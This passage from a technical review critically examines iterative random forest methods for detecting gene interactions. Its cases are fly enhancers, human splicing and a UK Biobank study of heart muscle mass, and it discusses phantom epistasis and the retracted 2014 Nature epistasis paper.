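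The paper then compared the resulting signed interactions with 11 published links among the gap genes, all repressive. A link between genes A and B counted as recovered if B appeared with a minus sign in a set that predicted A's region, or the other way round. The search recovered all 11 links, eight in both directions and three in only one.

This was a fairly easy test. The five lists contain 101 signed interactions in total, and a link needed only one match. The signs also follow almost directly from where the genes are active. If one gene represses another, the two tend to be active in different places, so the absence of one helps predict the region of the other. Two genes that a third factor confines to different places would give the same result without repressing each other.

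Not all the sets have the expected sign either. Giant's front region overlaps with one of the five stripes. The list for that stripe contains a set in which Krüppel is low, as expected from repression, but also one in which it is high. The study reports the set with the largest class difference in prevalence, which here is the one with low Krüppel (0.019, compared with 0.007 for the other).

Many of the sets had a precision above 80% on held-out pixels. The 300 training pixels and 105 test pixels came from a random split of a single 405-pixel map, so most test pixels probably had close neighbours in the training data. Neighbouring parts of an embryo tend to have similar gene activity, which makes predicting held-out pixels easier than making predictions for a new embryo or a mutant.

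### Splicing in human cells

The third application concerns splicing. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts out some segments and joins the rest. The segments it can keep are called exons, and the cell may include or skip a given exon. Basu and colleagues predicted whether each of 23,823 exons was included in K562, a human leukaemia cell line, from the binding of 107 transcription factors and from 11 histone marks. They counted an exon as included if it was present in more than 70% of the RNA copies and as excluded if it was present in fewer than 30%, and they left out exons in between.

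Because about 90% of the exons were in the included class, Basu and colleagues measured accuracy on the excluded ones. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.51, where guessing would give about 0.1. This was 7% better than an ordinary random forest. Accuracy could be lower on new genes, because exons from the same gene often carry similar marks and a random split can put some of them in the training data and others in the test data.

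The largest stable set had six members:

- RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA
- a form of the same enzyme with a phosphate group at a particular position (serine 2)
- the histone marks H3K36me3, H3K79me2, H3K9me1 and H4K20me1

The name of each mark gives the histone, the position on it and the number of methyl groups. H3K36me3, for instance, is histone H3 with three methyl groups on the lysine at position 36. The full set of six had a stability score of 0.5, whereas two of its five-member subsets scored 1.0. Each member belongs to at least one of those two subsets, so we cannot tell from the scores which member is doubtful.

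Basu and colleagues describe a possible AND rule, because many exons with high values of all six are included. But 90% of exons are included anyway, so even a perfect rule could raise the share only to 100%. Several of the six also tend to occur together on actively transcribed genes. They could therefore share decision paths because they all indicate active transcription, not because they act together on splicing. The cell does much of its splicing while it is still copying the gene, so we cannot tell from the data whether the marks influence splicing or the reverse.

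The comparison with the literature is less extensive here than for the flies. Earlier studies had linked H3K36me3 to splicing, and iRF found it again, but this confirms the importance of a single feature, not an interaction. Basu and colleagues also write that earlier work had identified H3K36me3 and H4K20me1 as essential for splicing patterns in the early embryo, but they cite a 1998 paper on needle biopsies of thymus tumours, evidently by mistake, so readers cannot check the claim from the article. Shared decision paths cannot establish the conclusion that the two marks interact directly.

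### Experiments that could settle the question

No one appears to have published a laboratory test of the third-order fly interactions or the six-feature splicing set. The experiments on gene pairs in heart cells, described later, tested predictions from a different dataset.

The reporter assay that supplied the labels for the fly data could also test an interaction directly. Researchers could take an enhancer that binds Zelda, Giant and Krüppel, destroy the binding sites for each protein alone and in every combination, and measure the activity of all eight versions, including the intact one. If activation requires all three proteins, only the intact version will be active. If one of them is a repressor, destroying its sites will leave the enhancer active, possibly in more cells.

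For splicing, Basu and colleagues suggest using CRISPR-based tools to change histone marks at chosen places and test whether the effects are non-additive. They also mention Co-ChIP, which can show whether two marks occur on the same nucleosome, the basic unit of packaged DNA, but not whether the marks affect splicing.

The later study *Specific histone modifications associate with alternative exon selection during mammalian development* applied iRF to a related splicing question, but it too was a computational analysis. Agreement with the literature has become one of the arguments for the method. In their 2022 theoretical paper, Behr and colleagues refer to "strong empirical evidence" that iRF succeeds in detecting interactions. In 2024, Behr and colleagues said they used iRF to select candidates from human genetic data partly because it had detected known interactions in biological case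 studies.

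## Searching human genetic data when the signal is weak

For fly enhancers, the forest's area under the precision-recall curve was about five times what guessing would give. Common genetic variants predict human traits far less well, because each usually has a tiny effect. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Qianru Wang, Tiffany Tang and colleagues, including the iRF developers Kumbier, Brown and Yu, adapted s-iRF to data on these variants. They called the adapted method low-signal signed iterative random forests (lo-siRF) and used it to choose gene pairs for experiments in heart cells.

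The team posted the study as a preprint in November 2023, revised it in May 2024, and published the final paper in *Nature Cardiovascular Research* in June 2025. Both preprint versions describe the same participants, variants and forest settings and report the same six loci, but the 2024 version adds several checks.

### A first attempt that failed

Cardiac hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart muscle. Thickening of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, raises the risk of heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and sudden death. One cause is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease, but in many people the thickening results from a mixture of genes and other factors such as high blood pressure.

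The team first tried to predict which people in UK Biobank had a diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, according to their billing codes. Few people have the disease, so a model that predicted "no disease" for everyone would be right almost every time. The team therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients and the share of other people that a model classifies correctly. The model that predicts "no disease" for everyone scores 50% on this measure.

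No method, including s-iRF, exceeded 50% in the prediction check, so the team followed the PCS framework and stopped before interpreting the forest. The check matters because even a forest grown on pure noise has decision paths, and some features will appear together on them by chance.

A diagnosis is also a crude measure because it puts everyone without the disease in one group, whether their heart muscle is thin or almost thick enough for a diagnosis. The team decided it needed a finer measure and turned to heart scans.

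### Measuring the heart from scans

At the time of the analysis, UK Biobank had magnetic resonance images of the heart for 44,503 people. The team used an existing neural network to mark the muscle of the left ventricle in each image. The network's developers had trained it on hand-outlined scans from 4,875 participants.

The team combined the marked areas across the slices of a scan to get the volume of the muscle. They multiplied the volume by a standard density of 1.05 grams per millilitre to get its mass, then divided the mass by body surface area, estimated from height and weight. For example, 95 ml of muscle weighs about 100 g, so a person with that much muscle and a body surface area of 2 m² has a left ventricular mass index of about 50 g/m².

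After quality checks, the team kept 29,661 unrelated people who described themselves as White British and had similar genetic ancestry. Differences in ancestry can make variants appear to affect a trait when they do not. The team used one ancestry group to improve its chance of finding reliable interactions, but warned that the results may not apply to other groups.

It then split the participants at random into 15,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 9,661 for testing. UK Biobank had measured about 805,000 variants directly and inferred the rest from known correlations between variants, for a total of about 15 million.

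### From 15 million variants to 1,405

Fifteen million variants form about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and most variants have nothing to do with the heart. Lo-siRF therefore first filters the variants by GWAS. The team ran two GWASs on the 15,000 training participants, one with the program PLINK and one with BOLT-LMM, which uses a different statistical model. Both adjusted for sex, age, height, weight and five measures of ancestry.

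The team ran the GWAS with two programs so that the later results would depend less on the choice of either one. They kept the 1,000 variants with the smallest p-values from each GWAS. The two lists shared 595 variants, which left 1,405 different variants, or just under a million pairs.

It had also tried keeping 500 or 2,000 variants per program, and removing variants closely correlated with a stronger one. It chose 1,000 per program without this removal because that version predicted heart mass best in the validation group.

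The filter ranks each variant by its individual effect, so it can discard one that matters only in combination with another, especially if the other is rare, as in Mackay and Moore's example. It can also miss a common variant that raises heart mass in some people and lowers it in others.

The filter is much less strict than the usual GWAS threshold. The 1,405 variants include every variant that reached genome-wide significance and many that did not. In the 2024 version, the team acknowledges that a better filter is possible and suggests MAPIT, which looks for variants whose effects depend on other variants without first identifying those other variants.

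### Comparing the heaviest hearts with the lightest

The second step turns the mass index into a yes-or-no outcome. The 2023 version justifies this as a way to reduce noise, and the 2024 version gives a more concrete reason. When the team tried to predict the index itself, every model had an *R*² slightly below zero in the validation group. *R*² is the share of the variation that a model explains, and always predicting the average gives zero. The team could not interpret these models either, under the same rule that had ended the diagnosis analysis.

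It therefore compared the people with the highest 15% of values with those with the lowest 15% and left out everyone in between. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, it repeated the analysis with 20% and 25% at each end.

The team set separate cut-offs for men and women because men tend to have a higher index, and with a single cut-off the forest would have compared mostly men with mostly women. Depending on the percentage of people taken from each end, the high group began at 55.4 to 58.5 g/m² for men and at 43.8 to 46.1 g/m² for women. With 25% at each end, an index of 45 g/m² put a woman in the high group and a man in the low group.

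The split excludes half the participants at the widest threshold and 70% at the narrowest. It also changes the question, because variants that distinguish the extremes may matter less among people in between. The team accepts that the approach makes sense only if the contrast between high and low is scientifically interesting, and argues that it is here because people with a high index are the ones relevant to hypertrophy.

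### Growing the forest

For each threshold, the team trained s-iRF on the high and low groups, drawn from 10,000 of the 15,000 training participants. The team used three iterations, 500 trees per forest and 50 bootstrap samples. A plus sign on a variant usually means a person carries one or two copies of the altered letter, and a minus sign that the person carries none.

The team also gave the random intersection trees a depth of 3 with five children per node, instead of a depth of 5 with two children. By the survival formula given earlier, a set of features that lies on 10% of the paths would appear in the results of about 99% of searches, compared with 1.5% under the 2018 settings. The looser search suits a weak signal, because relevant sets may be on few paths, but it also makes a high stability score easier to obtain.

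The two GWASs had adjusted for age and ancestry, but the forest used only the genetic variants as features and predicted high or low values of the unadjusted index. Small differences in ancestry could therefore have influenced the paths, although restricting the analysis to one ancestry group should have limited this.

### What 55% accuracy means

In the validation group, s-iRF had a balanced accuracy of about 55%. The 2024 version also gives an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.58. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the high group gets a higher predicted score than one from the low group, so guessing would give 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

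The result is unlikely to be due to chance. About 2,000 of the 5,000 validation participants fall into the high or low group (20% at each end), so the accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and is more than four standard errors above 50%. It may be slightly too high because the team had used the same people to choose among six versions of the filter, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 50%.

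The signal is still very weak. If the mass index and the forest's predictions both followed normal distributions, an accuracy of 55% at the 20% threshold would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09 in the whole population, and the predictions would explain about 0.8% of the variation in heart mass. If nobody were left out, the same predictions would correctly classify heart mass as above or below average only 53% of the time. Some of the improvement over the failed regression therefore comes from testing the model on easier cases.

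The team compared s-iRF with two forms of logistic regression, an ordinary random forest and a support vector machine. For the 2024 version, they added a neural network, an automated combination of many models and a polygenic risk score, which adds up the separate effects of variants. s-iRF had the best result on every measure at every threshold, except at 15%, where it came second in accuracy. But the team describes its accuracy in the 2024 version as "on par or better", and with a standard error of one percentage point, a small lead is weak evidence that s-iRF is more accurate.

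The most relevant comparison for epistasis is with logistic regression, because it adds up the effects of variants on the log-odds scale. A forest that predicts only slightly better may have captured little beyond the variants' separate effects. The overall accuracy of 55% therefore gives almost no information about whether any two variants interact.

The team defends the weak predictor by saying that lo-siRF is meant to recommend candidates for experiments, and that the prediction check is only a minimum requirement. This is reasonable, because an interaction that explains a tiny share of the variation between people can still reveal how heart cells control their size. But the weaker the predictor, the more of its decision paths reflect noise, so the method depends more on the later steps to separate real candidates from false ones.

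### Scoring a locus for each person

The last step ranks groups of variants because the ranking of single variants was extremely unstable. One reason is linkage disequilibrium, which lets the trees use any of several nearly identical variants, so each pair of variants appears on only a few paths.

The team used the program ANNOVAR to assign each variant to exactly one locus, either a gene or the gap between two genes. Grouping variants this way is like merging several measurements of one protein. The random intersection trees then looked for sets of loci.

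Simply counting how often a locus appears in the forest would favour loci with many variants. The team therefore defined a local stability importance score for each person:

LSI(*G*, *i*) = *D*(*G*, *i*) / |*T*|

Here *G* is a signed locus or a signed interaction between loci, *i* is a person, and |*T*| is the number of trees in the forest. *D*(*G*, *i*) is the number of trees in which person *i*'s decision path contains at least one variant, with the right sign, from every locus in *G*.

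The invented example below shows one person's paths through a forest of five trees. Locus A contains the variants a1, a2 and a3, and locus B contains b1 and b2. The variants c and d belong to other loci.

| Tree | Splits on the person's path | Counts for {A+, B+}? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1+, c−, b2+ | Yes |
| 2 | a1+, a3+, c+ | No, nothing from B |
| 3 | b1+, a2+, b2+ | Yes, once |
| 4 | a2−, b1+ | No, wrong sign for A |
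| 5 | c−, d+ | No, nothing from A or B |

The score for the interaction {A+, B+} is 2/5, or 0.4. For single loci, the same formula gives 0.6 for both A+ (trees 1, 2 and 3) and B+ (trees 1, 3 and 4).

Each tree counts at most once, however many variants from a locus are on the path. A locus with more variants still has more chances to appear on the path. The next step largely removes this advantage by comparing the scores of people with high and low heart mass in the same forest, since the locus has the same number of variants for both groups.

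### From scores to a ranking

The team used a permutation test to check whether the scores differed between the two groups. Suppose three people with a high mass index have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for some interaction, and three with a low index have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The group averages differ by 0.3. There are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two labelled groups of three, and two of them give a difference of at least 0.3 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. In the heart study, the team shuffled the validation participants' labels 10,000 times for each test.

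The team tested only candidates that had passed earlier checks. For single loci, it chose the 25 with the highest average scores among the 5,000 training participants whose data had not been used to grow the forest. For interactions, it required a stability score above 0.5 and applied two of s-iRF's null metrics, the increase in precision and the independence of feature selection.

Both preprints describe a lenient requirement for the null metrics, a "stability score" above zero for each. Taken literally, this means each metric had to be positive in only one of the 50 bootstrap samples, whereas Kumbier and colleagues required at least half. The leniency probably didn't affect the final list, because the 2024 version reports that the chosen interactions all had stability scores close or equal to 1.

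The independence metric is important because the permutation test cannot separate additive from non-additive pairs. For example, the additive pair from the section on s-iRF would pass the permutation test because its scores would differ clearly between the two groups.

Finally, a locus or interaction had to have a p-value below 0.1 at all three thresholds. The team used the average p-value to rank those that passed. If both the plus and minus versions of the same locus or interaction passed, the team used the smaller value.

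Everyone in the extreme 15% is also in the extreme 25%, so the same chance difference can appear in all three tests. Passing all three at 0.1 would therefore give a combined p-value of 0.001 only if the tests were independent. Among 25 loci with no effect, the expected number of false positives is between 0.025, if the tests were independent, and 2.5, if they always agreed. The 2024 version describes the p-values mainly as a way to rank candidates, and says that treating them as evidence of statistical significance would require assumptions that often fail in practice.

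### Six loci and three interactions

The procedure selected six loci, which contain 283 of the 1,405 variants. The team named each locus after the nearest gene, or after two genes separated by a semicolon if the locus lies between them.

| Locus | Selected on its own? | Interaction with *CCDC141*? |
|---|---|---|
| *CCDC141* | Yes | |
| *IGF1R* | Yes | Yes, ranked first |
| *TTN* | Yes | Yes |
| *LOC157273;TNKS* | No | Yes |
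| *MIR588;RSPO3* | Yes | No |
| *LSP1* | Yes | No |

*TTN* encodes titin, a very large muscle protein, and *IGF1R* encodes a growth factor receptor. *CCDC141*, which is more active in the heart than in most other tissues, lies next to *TTN* on the genome, while *IGF1R* is on a different chromosome. The search found no stable interactions among three or more loci, which the team attributes to the weak signal.

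The *IGF1R* result shows most clearly what the method adds to a GWAS. None of the variants the team linked to this gene reached genome-wide significance in either GWAS. They passed the filter because it kept the top 1,000 variants whether or not they were significant, and the forest then used them often enough to put the locus on the list.

The team calls the *TNKS* locus "hypostatic", meaning that its effect was stable only in combination with *CCDC141*. The locus may still have an effect of its own. Its variants passed the GWAS filter, which kept only the strongest individual associations, and a locus could be left off the list because its p-value was above 0.1 at just one of the three thresholds.

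All three interactions include *CCDC141*, and according to the 2024 version, the same variant at that locus, rs7591091, appeared most often in each. *CCDC141* may influence the effects of several other genes, but the reweighting in iRF can also produce this pattern, as it may have done with Giant and Twist in the fly data. The independence metric should remove partners that appear with a strong feature only by chance, as long as the features are not otherwise correlated.

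The interactions also had small effects. The 2024 version reports precision values close to 0.5, so about half the people with an active interaction had high heart mass. The high and low groups were about the same size, so an interaction with no effect would also have a precision of about 0.5. The stability scores close to 1 are compatible with such small effects.

As further support, the team reports that earlier studies had linked 90% of the 283 variants to several measures of heart function, such as pulse rate. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the 1,122 variants that lo-siRF did not select. Many of those may have similar links, since all 1,405 variants had passed a filter for association with heart mass.

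### Leaving out people with high blood pressure

High blood pressure makes the heart work harder and can thicken its muscle. A variant that raises blood pressure could therefore be associated with heart mass without acting on the heart itself. For the 2024 version, the team repeated the analysis without the 7,371 people who had reported high blood pressure or had a diagnosis of it, which left 22,290 people.

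All three interactions and every locus except *MIR588;RSPO3* remained on the list. That locus was no longer stable at all three thresholds. The team also tested the 283 variants for association with high blood pressure, and none reached even the lenient threshold of 10⁻⁵. The smallest p-value, 5 × 10⁻⁵, was for a variant in the *MIR588;RSPO3* locus, which fits with that locus dropping off the list. Even after correction for 283 tests, this p-value would be about 0.014.

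The rerun makes it less likely that blood pressure explains the three interactions, although the team says it cannot completely rule this out. People without a diagnosis still differ in blood pressure, and some may have undetected hypertension.

The rerun is much weaker as evidence that the interactions are real. It included three quarters of the original participants, and the team used the same 1,405 variants without repeating the GWAS filter, so a chance pattern in the first analysis could easily have survived.

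### Which people informed which decision

A result is most convincing when it is tested on people whose data were not used to select it. In the preprints, the participants were assigned to the steps as follows.

| Participants | Use |
|---|---|
| All 15,000 in the training group | GWAS filter |
| 10,000 of them | Growing the forests and searching for interactions |
| The other 5,000 of them | Choosing the 25 loci to test |
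| 5,000 in the validation group | Choosing the size of the filter, the prediction check and the permutation tests |
| 9,661 in the test group | No analysis described |

The team got the most important separation right by growing the forests on one group and running the permutation tests on another. A pair therefore could not pass merely because the trees had fitted noise in the training data.

Other steps also used overlapping data. The 5,000 people whose data helped to choose the 25 loci had already contributed to the GWAS filter, so they were not fully independent. Because the filter was applied before the bootstrap sampling, all 50 samples started from the same 1,405 variants, and the stability scores cannot show whether a slightly different group of people would have led to a different list. The validation group was also used for several purposes, including choosing among six filters,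 though that choice probably gave it only a small influence on the candidates.

The main text and methods of the 2024 version mention the test group only when describing the split. The team cites that split as one of its safeguards against overfitting and says a formal replication was not feasible because no other large study combined heart scans with genetic data. The test group could have partly substituted for a replication. The team could have kept the forests and the three interactions fixed, calculated the test participants' scores and repeated the permutation tests. Depending on the threshold, about 2,900 to 4,800 test participants would have been in the high or low group, almost twice as many as in the validation group.

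## Ruling out statistical artefacts before going to the laboratory

Two loci can pass every step of lo-siRF without interacting. One well-understood cause is an unmeasured genetic variant. Problems of this kind led to the retraction of a prominent report of epistasis in humans.

### How an unmeasured variant imitates an interaction

Suppose a mutation that raises a trait by 10 units arose on a chromosome near two harmless alleles, A and B. Most descendants of that chromosome still carry all three. A study measures A and B but not the mutation. The table shows 100 invented chromosomes from such a population.

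| Alleles present | Chromosomes | With the mutation | Average effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 15 | 12 | +8 |

The mutation acts alone, yet the averages look like trait 3 in the opening section, where neither variant has an effect without the other. Adding separate effects for A and B explains 49% of the variation in the mutation, and including the product A × B raises this to 77%. A regression therefore assigns part of the mutation's effect to the product. People carry two copies of the chromosome, which roughly halves the product's coefficient in this example but does not remove it. A decision tree fitted to the averages would split on B only where A is present, as it would for a real AND rule.

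Geneticists call this phantom epistasis. They measure linkage disequilibrium by *r*², the squared correlation between two variants, which is 0 for uncorrelated variants and 1 for interchangeable ones. In the example, *r*² is only 0.08 between A and B, and 0.32 between each of them and the mutation.

De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, worked out when the problem occurs. They considered the usual regression for a pair of markers,

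*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + ε,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the genotypes, measured from their averages, and a third, unmeasured variant causes all the genetic differences in *y*. If the two markers together predict the causal variant perfectly, β₁₂ is zero because the sum leaves nothing for the product to explain. It is also zero if one marker is independent of the other marker and the causal variant. Phantom epistasis requires all three to be correlated, but imperfectly. Researchers cannot check this directly, because they can only calculate the correlation between the two markers.

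To see how often the problem would mislead a study, de los Campos and colleagues simulated traits on real UK Biobank genotypes. One additive variant on chromosome 1 explained 0.5% or 1% of the variation in the trait. They chose one marker next to the variant and another at increasing distances, then tested for an interaction between the two markers at the 5% level. With 250,000 people and the larger effect, the test found a false interaction in up to 28% of cases. The rate was highest when the two markers had an *r*² between 0.1 and 0.2, and it returned to about 5% only when *r*² fell below 0.01, which typically required a distance of 1.5 to 2 million letters of DNA. With 10,000 people, the rate was not much above 5%, because the test had too little power to detect the small spurious effect.

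Two markers can appear to interact because of a single causal variant, even when the *r*² between them is zero. *Properties of Local Interactions and Their Potential Value* gives an example in which the four combinations of the markers' alleles are equally common, so the markers are uncorrelated. A recessive causal variant lies on only one of the four. The one person in 16 who has two copies of that combination differs from everyone else, so a test would report an interaction between the markers.

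### The retracted study of gene activity

In February 2014, a group led by Gibran Hemani and Joseph Powell reported in *Nature* that they had found many interactions between common variants affecting human gene activity. *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (Hemani, Powell and colleagues, 2021) later described the analysis. The group had used blood samples from 846 people to test every pair of 528,509 variants against the activity of 7,339 genes, about 10¹⁵ tests in all. They found 501 interactions that passed a very strict threshold, and 30 of these replicated in two other datasets totalling 2,131 people. Most of the 501 were between a variant near the affected gene and one on a different chromosome.

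Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, then examined 450 people whose whole genomes had been sequenced. They replicated many of the interactions, but in each case a single third variant, visible only in the sequencing data, could explain all of the apparent epistasis. One would expect an artefact of linkage disequilibrium to replicate, since populations with similar ancestry have similar correlations between neighbouring variants.

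Hemani's group objected in *Response to: An alternative explanation for apparent epistasis* that Wood and colleagues had failed to replicate 19 of the 30 interactions, including all those between different chromosomes. An unmeasured variant can't be close to two markers on different chromosomes, so the group argued that Wood's explanation did not apply to the interactions between chromosomes.

The group later found another problem with these pairs. If a nearby variant has a large effect on a gene but the measured marker tracks it imperfectly, people still differ according to the hidden variant after the regression removes the marker's effect. The remaining values then form clusters, but the standard F-test for interactions assumes they form a bell curve. In theory and in simulations, Hemani and colleagues found that the clusters can inflate the test's results even when the second marker is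 on another chromosome. De los Campos and colleagues argue that the shape of the distribution should not matter in very large samples, but 846 people is a small sample for a GWAS.

This second artefact may not account for every original result. False interactions in the simulations seldom replicated at the strict threshold. The directions of their effects also agreed between datasets no more often than expected by chance, whereas the directions in the original study had agreed.

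In August 2021, *Nature* published *Retraction Note* (Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues, 2021), which states that the authors could no longer tell whether the associations came from biology or from inflated statistics. All of them accepted this new interpretation, but Greg Gibson opposed the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), he argued that it would discourage scientists from correcting themselves, and that by the same standard as many as one in four papers in *Nature* and *Science* should be retracted. Powell told Retraction Watch that the group had first sent *Nature* a short warning about the test in October 2015, nearly six years before the retraction.

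### *CCDC141* and *TTN*: neighbours on one chromosome

Wood's explanation could apply to the heart study's interaction between *CCDC141* and *TTN*. The two genes lie side by side on chromosome 2 and together span only about half a million letters. In de los Campos's simulations, false interactions were most common at a distance of about 150,000 letters, and their rate stayed above 5% up to about a million.

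*Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* calls the linkage disequilibrium between the selected variants low because every pair has an *r*² below 0.6, the default threshold in FUMA, the program the team used to annotate the variants. That threshold is too high to rule out phantom epistasis. An *r*² of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, and the simulations produced the most false interactions at values well below the threshold, between 0.1 and 0.2. The actual *r*² values for the *CCDC141*–*TTN* pairs would be more informative.

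The team also offers evidence that the two loci have separate roles. Earlier studies had linked each gene to heart mass, although some assumed that *CCDC141* variants act by changing the activity of *TTN*. The team then checked whether the interacting variants cluster where the two genes meet. Variants within 10,000 letters of *CCDC141* were rarer among the interacting *TTN* variants than among the other *TTN* variants (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹), and the reverse comparison gave a weaker result in the same direction (p = 0.02). This is evidence against an artefact confined to the boundary. However, phantom epistasis can also occur between variants much more than 10,000 letters apart.

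The density of the heart study's data is a better argument for the team. The study started with 15 million variants, most of them inferred from neighbouring variants, whereas Hemani's original study used only directly measured ones. A common causal variant in this region was probably among the 15 million, and if it had a clear effect on heart mass, it probably passed the GWAS filter. But the team excluded very rare variants and those it could not infer reliably. A forest can also use a correlated substitute when the causal variant is not a candidate at a split. Hemani and colleagues found that realistic errors in inferring the causal variant were enough to leave the interaction test inflated.

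The small sample also does not help distinguish a real interaction from a phantom one once the search has returned a pair. The forests compared 3,000 to 5,000 people, and in a sample that small, phantom effects and real interactions of the same size are equally hard to detect.

Even if the variants interact, they may not act through the genes the loci are named after. Only 14% of the variants in or correlated with the *CCDC141* locus are associated with the activity of *CCDC141*, while 22% are associated with the splicing of another gene in the region, *FKBP7*. Nearly half of those at the *TTN* locus are associated with the activity of *FKBP7*. Variants at both loci might therefore affect heart mass through the same gene.

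Researchers could test the alternative explanation as Wood's group did, by adding other variants from the region to the model one at a time and checking whether the interaction disappears. Hemani and colleagues recommend routinely adjusting for the best-supported additive variants. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* describes another approach, in which researchers reconstruct how the chromosomes in a sample are related and calculate how large an effect an omitted variant would need to produce the apparent interaction. If the required effect is implausibly large, phantom epistasis is unlikely.

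### *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*: different chromosomes

The top-ranked pair, *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*, is much less likely to have this problem. A variant near *CCDC141* should be independent of variants near *IGF1R*, so the three-way correlation that produces phantom epistasis is missing. When de los Campos and colleagues put their second marker on chromosome 2 instead of chromosome 1, the rate of false interactions stayed very close to 5%.

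The artefact that Hemani's group found between chromosomes is also unlikely here. It requires a variant with a large effect, and such variants are common for gene activity but not for traits such as heart mass. Hemani and colleagues expect the problem to be minor for most complex traits.

This leaves chance and additive effects as the main alternative explanations. Lo-siRF's independence metric is meant to remove additive pairs, but it does not directly compare an additive model with a non-additive one. Yu's group had already developed a test that makes this comparison.

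### Comparing additive and non-additive trees

The test is part of epiTree, which Behr and colleagues developed with several people who later worked on the heart study. The test compares a sum of two decision trees with a single tree. They tried it on red hair, a trait with a strong genetic signal and a previously reported interaction.

They took 15,000 UK Biobank participants with red hair and 15,000 without, then set aside 4,000 of the 30,000 for testing. To reduce the number of features, they used a program called PrediXcan to estimate the activity of about 10,000 genes in each person's skin from the person's genetic variants. iRF then searched the other 26,000 people for candidate interactions. For each candidate pair, the test works as follows:

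1. Fit both models to the training data.
2. Calculate how probable each model makes the hair colours in the test data. If the single tree does no better than the sum, set the p-value to 1.
3. Otherwise, draw bootstrap samples from the test data and use the additive model to simulate hair colours for each sample.
4. The p-value is the share of samples in which the simulated hair colours favour the single tree more strongly than the real ones do.

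For larger sets, the additive model divides the genes into two groups and gives each group its own tree. The test uses whichever division predicts best, so a set of three cannot pass merely because two of its members interact. Such sets did pass the independence metric described in the section on s-iRF.

The forest predicted red hair well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for penalised logistic regression and 0.88 for an ordinary random forest. Behr and colleagues kept candidates that appeared in at least half of 50 bootstrap searches, then removed those with genes in strong linkage disequilibrium, which in practice meant every pair on the same chromosome. That rule would have excluded *CCDC141* and *TTN* before the final test.

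The filters left 10 pairs, 6 sets of three and 2 sets of four. Most centred on two regions, around the pigmentation gene *MC1R* on chromosome 16 and around *ASIP* on chromosome 20. Several pairs linking the two regions passed the test. *Genome-wide study of hair colour in UK Biobank* had already reported this interaction, which makes biological sense because the ASIP protein binds to the receptor that *MC1R* encodes. The earlier study used the same database, so the match is a useful positive control but not an independent replication.

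The 18 sets also represent fewer than 18 separate interactions. Eight of the genes lie close to *MC1R* and can act as proxies for it. One of them, *TUBB3*, formed a significant pair with *ASIP*, but a single variant strongly associated with red hair contributed a quarter of the weight in *TUBB3*'s estimated activity. A set of three genes that passed the test included two neighbours on chromosome 16, and Behr and colleagues could not rule out linkage as the explanation.

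The pair *ASIP* and *DEF8* illustrates the value of held-out data. Logistic regression found a highly significant interaction between them. On the test data, however, the prediction error was 0.622 for the additive trees and 0.630 for the single tree, so adding the interaction made the predictions slightly worse. Neither test found a significant interaction between *CDK10* and *SIAH2*. According to the paper's results section, this pair cannot be reported as a significant finding, but the discussion lists it among the paper's novel interactions.

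Balancing the sample could make purely additive effects in the population look like an interaction. Red hair occurs in about 4.5% of the participants, and equalising the two groups multiplies everyone's odds of having it by about 21. Suppose that the probability of red hair in the population is 1% with neither of two variants, 3% with one, 4% with the other and 6% with both, which is additive. In the balanced sample, the first three probabilities become 18%, 39% and 47%. Adding the effects would predict 69% for people with both variants, but the actual figure is 57%.

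Behr and colleagues also applied epiTree to multiple sclerosis, where the signal was much weaker. The forests scored 0.58 for men and 0.63 for women on the same measure as before. iRF returned 209 interactions for men and 60 for women with a stability score above 0.5, all between different chromosomes. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 269 passed epiTree's test, and most had a p-value of exactly 1. Some may be real interactions that the test lacked the power to confirm. The forest in the heart study also scored 0.58, so a high stability score there is weak evidence of non-additivity.

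### Regression and MAPIT on the heart data

The 2024 version of the heart study compares lo-siRF with two established methods in an online supplement. One is an exhaustive search that fits a regression with a product term to each pair of variants. The other is MAPIT, which the team had suggested as a better filter. The main text presents the comparison as showing the limits of existing methods when the signal is weak.

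The regression search could easily miss a real interaction. The 1,405 filtered variants form 986,310 pairs, so a standard correction for multiple testing requires a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. In the 15,000 training participants, an interaction would have to explain about 0.2% of the variation in heart mass to have an even chance of reaching that threshold. By the earlier estimate, the whole forest explains only about 0.8%. A negative result from the regression search would therefore be only weak evidence against lo-siRF's candidates.

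MAPIT tests each variant once against all its possible partners combined. This takes only 1,405 tests, which allows a significance threshold of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

The team also ran SKAT-O and MAGMA, two programs that combine the evidence from all the variants in a region. Neither identified *IGF1R*. The team takes this as a sign that lo-siRF can find loci that other methods miss, but the result would be the same if *IGF1R* were a false positive.

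### How much epistasis matters in human traits

Geneticists who doubt the importance of epistasis point out that additive models explain most of the measured genetic variation in complex traits. Large searches for interactions between genes have also found little. Behr and colleagues cite one by Nag and colleagues that found no evidence of them in type 2 diabetes. The heart team accepts that estimates of the epistatic component are small on average, but notes that they vary greatly between traits.

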